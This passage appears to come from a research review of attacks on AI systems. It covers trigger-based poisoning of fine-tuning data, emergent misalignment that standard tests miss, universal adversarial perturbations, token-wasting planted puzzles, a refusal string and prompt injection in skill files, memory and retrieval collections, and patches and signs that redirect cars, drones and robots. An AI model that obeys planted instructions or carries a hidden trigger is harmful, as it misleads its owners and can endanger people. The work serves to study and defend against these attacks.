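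This fragility is less reassuring if the attacker can turn the context into a trigger. Clarke and colleagues, whose experiment with digits showed that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, found the same with number sequences. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the untouched model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts. A developer who tested the poisoned lists by training a model on them alone would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

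### Tests that look clean

Standard tests would probably catch a chatbot that recommends murder in one answer out of five. But real fine-tuning data usually mixes bad examples with many good ones, and Dubiński and colleagues found that such mixtures can hide misalignment from these tests.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a string of Python code. With 20% insecure code in the data, the rate of misaligned answers was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

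The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another test, the researchers used 6,000 recipes, with poisonous ingredients only in the fish dishes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Further training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary chats. After that, almost none of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 0.41% were misaligned when the questions came with the Python instruction. That rate is about 40 times the tolerance of one in 10,000 in the coding-assistant example.

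Programmers often ask coding assistants for Python, so a request for it would be a common trigger. But they rarely ask what the assistant would do as ruler of the world, and the experiments don't show how often a realistic request would lead to harm. The experiments do make it harder to limit the untrusted region to the subject of the poison. In the example, the owner suspected only the 2,000 kinds of request that involved databases. If the poison might have affected the rest, clearing all 10,000 would take 300 million checked suggestions instead of 60 million.

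### Results across models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, which they tested by having them complete 240 unfinished sentences. GPT-4o became misaligned again. To separate the effect of insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning in general, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 open-weight models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, were significantly worse than their secure-code copies in both training runs. Three others were significantly worse in only one run.

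This doesn't mean smaller models are safe, because insecure code is a fairly weak poison. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on other narrow datasets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that reported rates depend on the questions, the judging model and the cut-off for a bad answer, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment.

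Outside researchers can't easily test the strongest commercial models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026) described GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, as the largest frontier model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service. The effect has tended to grow with model size, but nobody has published a test on OpenAI's current flagship.

Researchers also disagree about whether developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues thought they could not, because their Qwen model kept improving at its narrow task after the misalignment began to appear. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that in five of the seven runs with misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task with no significant misalignment. But they identified the safe copies by comparing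 them with a model trained on clean data. A developer who doesn't suspect poisoning has no reason to make that comparison, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

### How much poison it takes

The experiments suggest that an attacker needs a large share of the fine-tuning data to change a model's behaviour everywhere, but only a few percent to change it when a cue is present.

| Change in behaviour | Poisoned examples | Share of data | Result |
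|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned generally, from insecure code | 4,500 | 75% | Mild misalignment |
| Misaligned generally, from bad health advice | 1,500 | 25% | Mild misalignment |
| Answers in German to "Michael" | 5,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% of answers |
| Takes on Hitler's identity in one format | 90 | 2.9% | Gives his name 31% of the time |
| Sounds like the 19th century to "Michael" | 600 | 2.9% | 71.9% of answers |

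The last row comes from Clarke and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. *Weird Generalization* had found that training on such names gave GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona, but had a much weaker effect on open-weight models. Clarke and colleagues got a strong effect in two open-weight models by adding 20,000 clean examples, whose answers were current bird names. In the second model, 600 examples with obsolete names produced the persona in 77.3% of answers, while 100 produced it in 7.7%, with the same total amount of data.

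All of these results come from fine-tuning, where the experimenter controlled the whole dataset. A dishonest contractor could plausibly supply 90 of a developer's examples, but is unlikely to supply a quarter of them. The effect would be rather unpredictable, so an attacker who wants the model to run a particular command would do better with an ordinary backdoor. Harmless-looking facts might suit an attacker who only wants the owner to stop trusting the model.

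## Single inputs and planted text that cause failure across many tasks

An attacker with no influence over a model's training can still make many tasks unsafe by controlling the finished model's input. These attacks are easier to undo than poisoning, because the weights are clean and the owner only has to remove the bad input. But the attacker doesn't need to get anything past a data filter months in advance, and can test the attack on the finished model or one like it.

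### One pattern for most pictures

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that adding a single faint pattern to almost any photograph can make an image classifier change its answer. If f is the classifier, x is a picture and δ is the pattern, the attacker's problem is to

choose δ to maximise the share of pictures x for which f(x + δ) is wrong

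while keeping every number in δ below some limit, so that people don't notice it. (The researchers actually counted how often the label changed, which is slightly different, since the original label was sometimes wrong already.)

The program goes through a sample of pictures one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change a picture's label, the program computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern and trims the result back to the limit. After several passes, the pattern changes the labels of most pictures in the sample.

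The researchers allowed a change of at most 10 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They used 10,000 pictures to make a pattern for each of six networks, then tested it on 50,000 others. The patterns changed between 78% and 94% of the labels. For one network, even 500 pictures, less than one for each of its 1,000 categories, were enough to make a pattern that changed more than 30% of labels.

The patterns also worked on networks they weren't made for, changing 39% to 74% of labels. Every rate above 70% came from using a pattern on a network similar in design to the one it was made for.

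Training a network to ignore these patterns helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned one network on pictures containing ten different patterns, then computed a new pattern for the retrained network. The new pattern changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%, and a second round of retraining brought no further improvement. Each network has many quite different universal patterns, so a network that learns to resist ten is still vulnerable to others.

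### Why the same change works on many inputs

A classifier divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. For a given picture, let r be the distance to the nearest boundary and n the direction that leads straight to it. If the boundary is nearly flat there, adding δ changes the label when

n · δ > r

A colour picture 224 pixels square, with three values per pixel, is a point in a space of about 150,000 dimensions. If δ has length 2,000 and a random direction, its component along n is typically about 2,000/√150,000, or 5. The paper's figures imply that r was usually around 50, so a random change of this length should rarely reach the boundary. In the experiment, random changes of length 2,000 altered only 10% of labels.

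If n pointed in an unrelated direction for every picture, no single δ could do much better than that. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed n for many pictures and found that most of these directions lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions. Within a space of 100 dimensions, a random δ of the same length typically has a component of 2,000/√100, or 200, along n. That is four times the distance needed, although about half the time it points away from the boundary. Random changes from such a space altered nearly 38% of labels, and the optimised pattern altered 85%.

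This probably also explains why patterns carry over between models. Networks trained on the same pictures rely on many of the same features, so their decision boundaries tend to have similar orientations.

### Universal text

The role of shared training data is easier to see in text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short strings of words that make a language system fail when added to any input. They call these strings triggers, but no backdoor is involved, since nobody tampered with the training. A program can't change a word by a tiny amount, as it can a pixel, so it estimates how much each possible replacement word would increase the errors on a batch of inputs, swaps in the best one and repeats.

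One of their tasks was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding one word to the second sentence cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where it did follow. On contradictory pairs, the most effective words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. The difference comes from the training data, where certain words appeared far more often with some answers than with others. The models had learned to use those words as a shortcut, which the attack exploited by adding them. A third model, which the researchers hadn't used to find the words, did just as badly, which is consistent with all three having learned the same shortcut.

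Longer strings were more effective but easier to notice. One added word reduced a model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues applied a similar search to chatbots. They used open-weight models to find suffixes that made the models comply with dangerous requests, and some of the suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots.

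Ordinary sentences have also caused errors in newer models that reason at length before answering. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) cite CatAttack, an attack in which a single irrelevant remark more than tripled the odds of a wrong answer. When they tried it on OpenAI's o1, accuracy on their own questions fell from 100% to 80%.

### Tests on commercial models

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, tried to make three commercial models describe any picture as if it were another picture of the attacker's choice, such as one of a cat. They had no access to the models' weights, so they used several open image models at once to compute a pattern for each of 100 target pictures. They computed each pattern using 20 pictures, then added it to 30 new ones.

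The table shows how often the attack worked on the new pictures, by three measures. For the first, a language model judged whether the description resembled that of the target picture. The other two count matches with three keywords for the target.

| Model | Judged similar | At least one keyword | All three keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 52.0% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 56.7% | 52.6% | 9.9% |
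| Claude 4.5 | 15.9% | 14.5% | 2.2% |

The first column overstates the attack's precision, because a similarity score of just over 0.3 counted as success. The attacker can often push the model toward the target but rarely gets a full description of it. A vague wrong answer may be enough for an attacker who only wants to make the model unreliable.

A universal pattern is also somewhat less effective than one computed for a single picture. An older method that computes a separate pattern for each picture succeeded 93.0% of the time on GPT-4o, but the rate fell to 3.3% when Lu and colleagues applied those patterns to new pictures. Their own method succeeded 61.7% of the time on new pictures when it computed the pattern from 20 pictures, but only 9.0% when it used two. With so few examples, the program finds a change that suits those pictures instead of one that works generally.

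They allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels, more than Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer between models remains limited when the changes must be very small. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are also well behind the current models. Claude, the newest of the three, resisted best, though this may have more to do with how Anthropic builds its models than with age.

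### Inputs that waste time and money

Some attacks make a model use more time or energy without changing its answer. A language model produces its output one token at a time, so an input that leads to more tokens takes more computation. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, 2020) introduced *sponge examples*, which are inputs designed to use as much time or energy as possible. They often made language models use 30 times as much of both, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *Attacking the Performance of Machine Learning Systems*. One increased the response time of Microsoft's online translator from a millisecond to six seconds. The effect on vision systems was weaker, probably because most of them do about the same amount of computation for every picture.

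Finding these inputs without access to the model's weights can be very slow. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that the attacker has to wait for the target's responses, which take longer as the inputs become more effective.

Reasoning models are a better target because the length of their reasoning varies so much. They can produce thousands of tokens hidden from the user before giving a short answer. Kumar and colleagues inserted an unrelated puzzle into documents that a model would consult, along with a plausible reason to solve it without mentioning it in the answer. In tests on nine models, the answers stayed on topic and accuracy usually changed by only a few points, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

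The largest result was a 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens for o1, partly because the original questions were so easy. The model normally needed about 160 tokens to answer them and used 7,440 under attack. On murder mysteries, its usage rose from 1,300 tokens to 7,710, a sixfold increase. The planted puzzle added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens in all five tests on o1, so its effect is closer to adding a fixed number of tokens each time the model reads the document than to multiplying the usual number.

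One poisoned answer from Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, would cost about 20 cents. The model used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, and Kumar and colleagues give its price as $50 per million tokens. If a chatbot read the poisoned page a million times, the bill would be about $195,000. The company running the chatbot would normally pay it, since most users have a free account or a flat subscription.

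Easier puzzles could be more effective than harder ones. Three early reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suggest that a task with many small steps keeps a model reasoning for longer because it can check each step and go back. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) likewise reports that text in a robot's surroundings reliably slows the robot down only if the text appears to call for more reasoning. Such a delay could be dangerous in a moving machine, even if it would only annoy a chatbot's user.

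The puzzles also transferred between models. One optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, a larger increase than a puzzle optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself produced. Newer models are not more resistant. Under the same kind of attack, OpenAI's o3-mini used about 2,200 tokens and GPT-5 about 3,600, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 used about 1,700 and Fable 5 about 3,900.

### Text that makes a model refuse

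Commercial chatbots have filters that stop a conversation when they detect dangerous content. Software that uses a chatbot has to handle these refusals. To help developers test this, an earlier version of Anthropic's instruction page *Handle streaming refusals* included a string of characters that made Claude refuse.

Anyone could copy the string into a page that Claude might read. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding it to every page of a personal blog to try to reduce spam written by language models. Claude's chat program paused the conversation when asked about the blog. The method was somewhat unreliable because the string worked only with certain formatting and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the live one.

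The string could also disrupt the work of someone who didn't mean to use it. If an application keeps the string in the conversation, every later request includes it and is refused too. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warned that storing the string once in a conversation could stop a service until someone removed it.

There is one account of this, but it is weak evidence because it comes from the blog of an AI agent built on Claude. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) reports that someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and that every scheduled run stopped when it fetched the page. Finding the cause took 12 hours. Removing the Wikipedia task didn't fix the problem, apparently because earlier runs had left the string in the agent's saved context.

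Frichette says that Anthropic has since disabled the string and that it no longer worked as of May 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* doesn't include it. The filters still respond to content that looks dangerous, so an attacker could presumably plant such content instead, though it would be less dependable than a purpose-made string. Anthropic now advises developers to send refused requests to another of its models. It also warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitoring program that only counts errors won't detect it.

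### Planted text and everything that reads it

Besides the refusal string and the puzzles, planted text can include instructions to the model. The model reads documents and the user's request together, as one *context*, so an instruction hidden in a document can influence the answer to any request.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that this problem comes from connecting models to outside data and tools. A chatbot that only talks can mislead its user, but an agent can also delete files, run programs or spend money before anyone reviews what it did. In 2025, Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw.

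One file can affect many of a coding agent's jobs. Besides the project's description and code, these agents often load *skill files*, which contain instructions for a particular type of work. Kumar and colleagues prepared one puzzle on a separate model, then inserted it unchanged into 90 skill files. The table shows how the poisoned files affected three agents.

| Agent | Model | Increase in reasoning tokens | Increase in output tokens |
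|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 4.3× | 3.7× |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8× | 4.2× |
| OpenCode | Kimi K2.6 | 12.7× | 2.1× |

The programs that the agents wrote passed all their tests, so checking the finished work wouldn't have revealed the attack. The researchers describe Claude Code as the most robust of the three because its reasoning increased least. But it wrote extra files to solve the puzzle, so its other output increased more than Codex's, and customers pay for those tokens too. Claude Code resisted better when the puzzle was in a project description or in code instead of a skill file, with reasoning increases of 1.4 and 1.1 times respectively. An agent has good reason to follow a skill file, which exists to give it instructions.

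These tests used a fairly harmless request. The model would be more likely to detect an instruction to steal a password, and even some of the puzzles failed because it detected possible manipulation. The results show that one text can work across many files and several agents, but they don't show how often it could make an agent do serious damage.

Shared memory can spread planted text even further. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and several agents may use the same notes. If an agent copies a planted instruction into its notes, it will read the instruction again during tasks unrelated to the original page. Deleting the page then no longer helps, much as removing the Wikipedia task didn't help clawtom.

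### Poisoned retrieval collections

Many companies connect a language model to a collection of their own documents. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the few passages that match it best and adds them to the model's context. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can influence the model's answers.

*PoisonedRAG*, which Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2024, was an early demonstration that planted text can make models give false answers. The researchers chose a question and a false answer, then added five texts to a collection of millions. The models gave the false answer more than 90% of the time. Each text had to resemble the question closely enough for the search program to select it, and support the false answer well enough for the model to repeat it. By default, the search program passed only five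 passages to the model, so the poisoned texts could take all five places and leave it no accurate source.

Five documents are far fewer than the 250 that produced a backdoor in pre-training experiments, but they affect much less, only one question and close variations of it. An attacker who wants to corrupt 1,000 unrelated questions would need about 5,000 documents. A planted instruction that doesn't depend on the question has a wider effect once the model reads it, but the search program may rarely select it because it doesn't closely match any particular question.

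*CODE* (2026) describes an attack on reasoning models that poisons a retrieval collection with contradictory material, which makes a model reason for much longer than it needs to. Kumar and colleagues also tested questions that rely on retrieved documents, but they inserted the puzzle directly into the documents the model received. Their figures therefore measure the effect of planted text that the model has read and don't account for the chance that a search program would miss it.

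### Which tasks each attack reaches

The chance of harm from planted text on a task t is roughly

p(t) = r(t) · s(t)

where r(t) is the chance that the text enters the model's context and s(t) is the chance that it then causes a harmful failure. An attacker can increase the breadth of the unsafe region simply by choosing a place that more tasks read from.

Suppose 2% of the requests to a company's assistant are about travel expenses, and the company tolerates one harmful failure in 10,000 requests (0.01%). An attacker plants text that causes harm 5% of the times the assistant reads it. We can use these invented figures to compare two places where the attacker could plant the text.

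| Location | Chance of reading it, travel requests | Chance of harm, travel requests | Chance of reading it, other requests | Chance of harm, other requests | Breadth of unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page about travel expenses | 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0005% | 2% |
| Memory file loaded every time | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

The text is the same in both cases, but putting it in the memory file makes the whole assistant unsafe. That file is probably harder for an attacker to reach, which is one reason to separate untrusted text from an agent's permissions and permanent notes.

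For a universal perturbation, r(t) is the chance that the attacker can alter the input. The pattern works on pictures of almost anything, but the attacker has to add it to each one. A website that screens uploaded photographs is exposed because attackers supply their own pictures. A hospital that takes its own scans is much safer, unless somebody tampers with the scanner or the files. A printed pattern doesn't have to be added to each picture, because the camera captures it with the rest of the scene.

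Planted text is easier to trace than poisoned training data. If the application logs what the model reads, an owner who finds a bad document can look up every request that included it. Only those requests, and anything the model saved or changed as a result, are then in doubt. No such log connects a poisoned training document to the answers it influenced. But the log doesn't help until somebody finds the planted document, and every task that reads from the same source is in doubt until then.

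## Adversarial patches and signs in the physical world

An adversarial patch changes one small area of a picture as much as the attacker likes, whereas a universal perturbation changes the whole picture slightly. The attacker needs only a printer to make a patch, but people can see it.

### How a patch is optimised

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues published a study of altered stop signs that image classifiers misread. They either put stickers on a stop sign or printed a large poster that still looked like one. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a patch that isn't tied to one object and works in almost any scene. To design one, the attacker's problem is to

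choose p to minimise E[ −log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where the average E is over random x, l and t

Here p is the patch and x is a photograph. The function A rotates and resizes the patch as t specifies, then pastes it onto the photograph at location l. Pr(ŷ | ...) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label, ŷ. The negative logarithm turns this into a loss, which is 0.01 when the probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The program can therefore lower the loss most by changing the patch to work in placements where it fails badly.

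Averaging the loss over random photographs, locations and sizes makes the patch reusable. Varying the photographs keeps it from depending on a particular background, varying the location lets it work anywhere in the picture, and varying the size simulates different distances. Brown and colleagues varied only the patch's location, size and rotation, but an attacker can also randomly vary its tilt and brightness to simulate different viewing angles and lighting. At each step, the program pastes the patch into a batch of photographs, calculates how each of the patch's pixels affects the loss, and adjusts the pixels accordingly.

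Changing a single pixel can fool a classifier on one small picture, but a patch meant to work everywhere has to be much larger, which makes it conspicuous. Even if its average loss is low, the patch may fail at some distances.

A classifier labelled a scene of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When researchers put a printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch also worked on a phone app whose model they hadn't used to design it, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

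"Adversarial Patch" suggests that the attack works because a classifier has to give each picture one label, so it learns to pick the most striking object, and the patch is more striking than any real one. The paper expects software that labels each object separately to report a toaster where the patch is and label everything else as before. Cars use such software, so attacks on road signs usually put the pattern on the sign itself.

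### The space in front of a patch

A patch's unsafe region is the set of viewing conditions c (the camera's position and direction, the light and the blur) under which the chance of harmful failure, p(c), exceeds the tolerance τ. For given light and blur, the region is a volume of space in front of the patch.

Some of the most useful measurements are for written signs. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put printed instructions in front of a small ground vehicle. Six vision-language models, which process both images and text, controlled the vehicle in turn. The table shows the results averaged over the six models.

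| | Easiest condition | Middle | Hardest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 93% at 1 metre | 77% at 3 metres | 23% at 5 metres |
| Viewing angle | 92% head-on | 71% at 45° | 15% at 60° |
| Light | 91% by day | 89% at dusk | 86% at night |
| Blur | 92% when clear | 77% when moderate | 41% when heavy |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint, which is hard to square with the result at 60°. Light mattered little. At four metres the average was still 60%, so the sign worked more often than not over something like a quarter-circle with a four-metre radius, about 13 square metres of floor. (They didn't test long distances and steep angles together.)

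But the unsafe region must extend beyond the conditions they tested, because an attack success rate of 15% is far above what any vehicle's owner would accept. The region also grows with the size of the sign. In a simulated city, GPT-4o followed the text 84% of the time when the object carrying it filled 5% of the picture, and 8% of the time when it filled 3%. A sign twice as wide and twice as tall looks the same size from twice as far away, so its unsafe region should cover about four times as much ground.

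### From distance and speed to frames

A moving camera stays in the unsafe region only briefly. If a patch works over a stretch of road d metres long, and a car travels at v metres per second with a camera that takes f frames per second, the number of affected frames is

N = f · d / v

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, use 20 frames per second and a range of 30 metres in their calculations. With those values:

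| Speed | Time in range | Frames affected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 13.4 seconds | 268 |
| 25 mph | 2.7 seconds | 54 |
| 30 mph | 2.2 seconds | 45 |
| 35 mph | 1.9 seconds | 38 |

If a car is travelling at 30 mph and its camera records 20 frames per second, a patch that works only between 20 and 30 metres away affects about 15 frames. Whether those frames matter depends on how the car uses the 30 or so unaffected frames it records over the last 20 metres.

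### Tests on commercial cars

In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They chose four models from popular brands, which they did not identify individually, and used three published methods for hiding a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the car's software. Because attackers wouldn't know that software, the researchers designed each pattern on two publicly available detectors. With the signs that each car could recognise, this gave 30 combinations, and they did three drives for each.

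The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, where it hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors that the attacker hadn't used to design the attack. The method with the best reported rate, 89.8%, didn't work on any of the cars.

One possible reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. These cars kept the detection until they had passed the sign's location, while ordinary object tracking keeps one for about three seconds at most.

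To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work the whole way. Let s be the shortest sighting, in seconds, that the car will remember. The car then has m = d/(v·s) chances to detect the sign. If the patch works on each chance with probability q, and the chances are independent, then

chance of hiding a real sign = q^m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − q)^m

The second formula applies because the car has to detect a false sign only once to store it in memory. When a car travels 30 metres at 30 mph, this memory can make a poor false sign more effective than a good hiding patch.

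| Shortest sighting remembered | Chances to detect | Hiding patch that works 90% of the time | False sign that works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.2 | 79% | 21% |
| One frame | 45 | 0.9% | 99% |

The real figures are probably less extreme, because consecutive frames look alike, so the chances aren't independent. But measured success varies greatly with distance. One method hid a stop sign from the detector it was designed for almost every time at 20 to 30 metres, but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%, and Wang and colleagues estimate that memory would cut this to 6.6%.

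Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car the attacks fooled did remember them. A simpler reason is that patterns designed on public detectors often don't work on a manufacturer's own software.

The tests also favoured the cars in two ways. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, which gave each car about six times as many frames per metre as at 30 mph. They also tested only hiding attacks on the cars, although their calculations suggest that false signs are the greater danger. For one published method, they estimate that, with memory taken into account, a hiding patch has a 12.4% chance of succeeding against unfamiliar detectors, compared with 64.2% for a false sign.

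*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's system in real driving. This is consistent with the later results, in which one car out of four was reliably vulnerable to certain patterns. An attacker who can test patterns on the same model of car could presumably find one that works, but a pattern that works on most cars on a road is much harder to make. The $1.50 of tape in Comiter's scenario probably wouldn't stop a whole city's cars.

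### Lane keeping

Remembering signs does not protect a system that steers continuously. In 2021, Takami Sato and colleagues described an attack on automated lane centring that uses a pattern resembling dirt on the road to make the software misjudge where the lane is.

Such an attack doesn't have to last long. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. At 60 mph, a heading error of two degrees would take it over the line in about a second, or 20 frames at the rate used above. The pattern also has to keep working as the attack moves the car and changes the camera's view of the road, and a test on still photographs can't show whether it does.

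### Boats and multiple sensors

Researchers at the University of Plymouth have tested attacks at sea. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) sets out a procedure for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The researchers applied it to Bauza, an experimental uncrewed vessel that the university operates and that supports the Royal Navy's anti-submarine work. To avoid risking a serious collision, they ran attacks on a smaller boat carrying a mock-up of Bauza's software.

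They report many vulnerabilities, from poisoning to adversarial patches, but published only highlights, partly to protect confidential information. They also warn that attacks and defences often behave differently at sea than in a laboratory, because light, reflections and other vessels keep changing the scene.

A vessel can also check its camera images against data from other sensors. A printed patch may hide a ship from a camera, but it doesn't change the ship's radar echo or the radio messages in which many ships report their position. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025), the same team combined several of these sources. They report that this removed up to 100% of the added error from successful patch attacks, and up to 35% from successful attacks that combined several perturbations. But an attacker can target more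 than one sensor. A buoy visible to both camera and radar, together with false position messages, could still fool a basic version of the system.

The protection that extra sensors provide depends on how the system combines their readings. If it reacts when any sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool all of them to hide the obstacle, but only one to create a false alarm. If it reacts only when all of them detect one, the reverse is true.

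Extra sensors help less with road signs, because radar can't read a speed limit. A map could supply the limit, but for 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the feature used anything except cameras. They put their test signs on a car park roof, where no map would have listed them, so maps can't explain why the attacks failed.

### Signs that robots read as instructions

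Some robots now use a vision-language model to decide what to do. An attacker can plant instructions for such a robot on a sign, much like hiding them in a web page. Ordinary words can work, so the attacker doesn't need a strange pattern.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to redirect drones and cars. Their program tried different wordings and colours on a set of pictures and kept the combination that most often produced the wrong command. They tested GPT-4o and InternVL, a small open-weight model, on pictures the program hadn't used. The table shows how often each model gave the command the attacker wanted.

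| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on (simulated) | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car (simulated) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car in traffic (street photographs) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
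| Small robot car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the wrong command even when no sign was present, so the sign accounts for only about 18 points of its 51.3% in the street photographs. The tests in the last two rows used printed signs and a real camera, but their scores appear to count commands given for photographs, not collisions.

Burbano and colleagues also simulated a full flight, in which the drone's view changed as it moved. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With one, it landed on a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. Unlike the attacks on commercial cars, this attack was no less successful in the complete system, probably because little else in the system could correct the model, and because the attackers had designed the sign on the same model that controlled the drone and knew its standing instructions.

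The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In the landing test with GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time in the best colours, while signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time. Optimising both raised the figure to 72.8%. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, and using another language could keep some passers-by from noticing the attack. In one robot car test, GPT-4o's written reasoning included the risk of a collision but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

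Attacks on the ground vehicle that Ling and colleagues tested had similar results, with success rates from 80% to 98% across six models. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained the word the sign was meant to produce, which is easier to achieve than making the vehicle move dangerously.

Attacks on planning models for a robot arm succeeded less often. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three baskets, and put a paper note in each scene. They asked three models where the arm should put a piece of fruit. Across 20 different notes, the attack succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers scored only the written plans and never moved the arm.

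These averages combine notes with very different success rates. Plain labels never worked, but notes written as if they had the authority of an operator or a safety system succeeded 57% to 80% of the time with GPT-4o and Gemini. Giving the robot the full sorting rule, instead of just naming the right basket, almost doubled Gemini's failure rate, from 21.3% to 41.2%. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest this happens because the note can overwrite a stated rule.

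The model's stated reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks, so the models were noticing it. The researchers say Qwen resisted because it overlooked text in the scene, and warn that a more prominent note might work. But Qwen also explicitly rejected the note in about a fifth of the failed attacks, which inattention can't explain. Blocking out all text in the picture stopped every attack, but it would also make a robot of little use for tasks that require reading, such as sorting medicines or finding a shelf in a warehouse.

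All three studies rely heavily on GPT-4o, which is well behind current models, so the rates may not apply to robots built now. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) covers some newer models and a different victim, a person wearing a device that describes their surroundings. Its scenarios include false exit directions and stairs that the device wrongly describes as safe.

### Use outside research

There is little evidence of real attacks. Walter and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI operators which suggests that some adversarial attacks may already have happened outside research. But the survey covers attacks on AI in general, so it doesn't show that anyone has used a patch or a sign to harm a vehicle.

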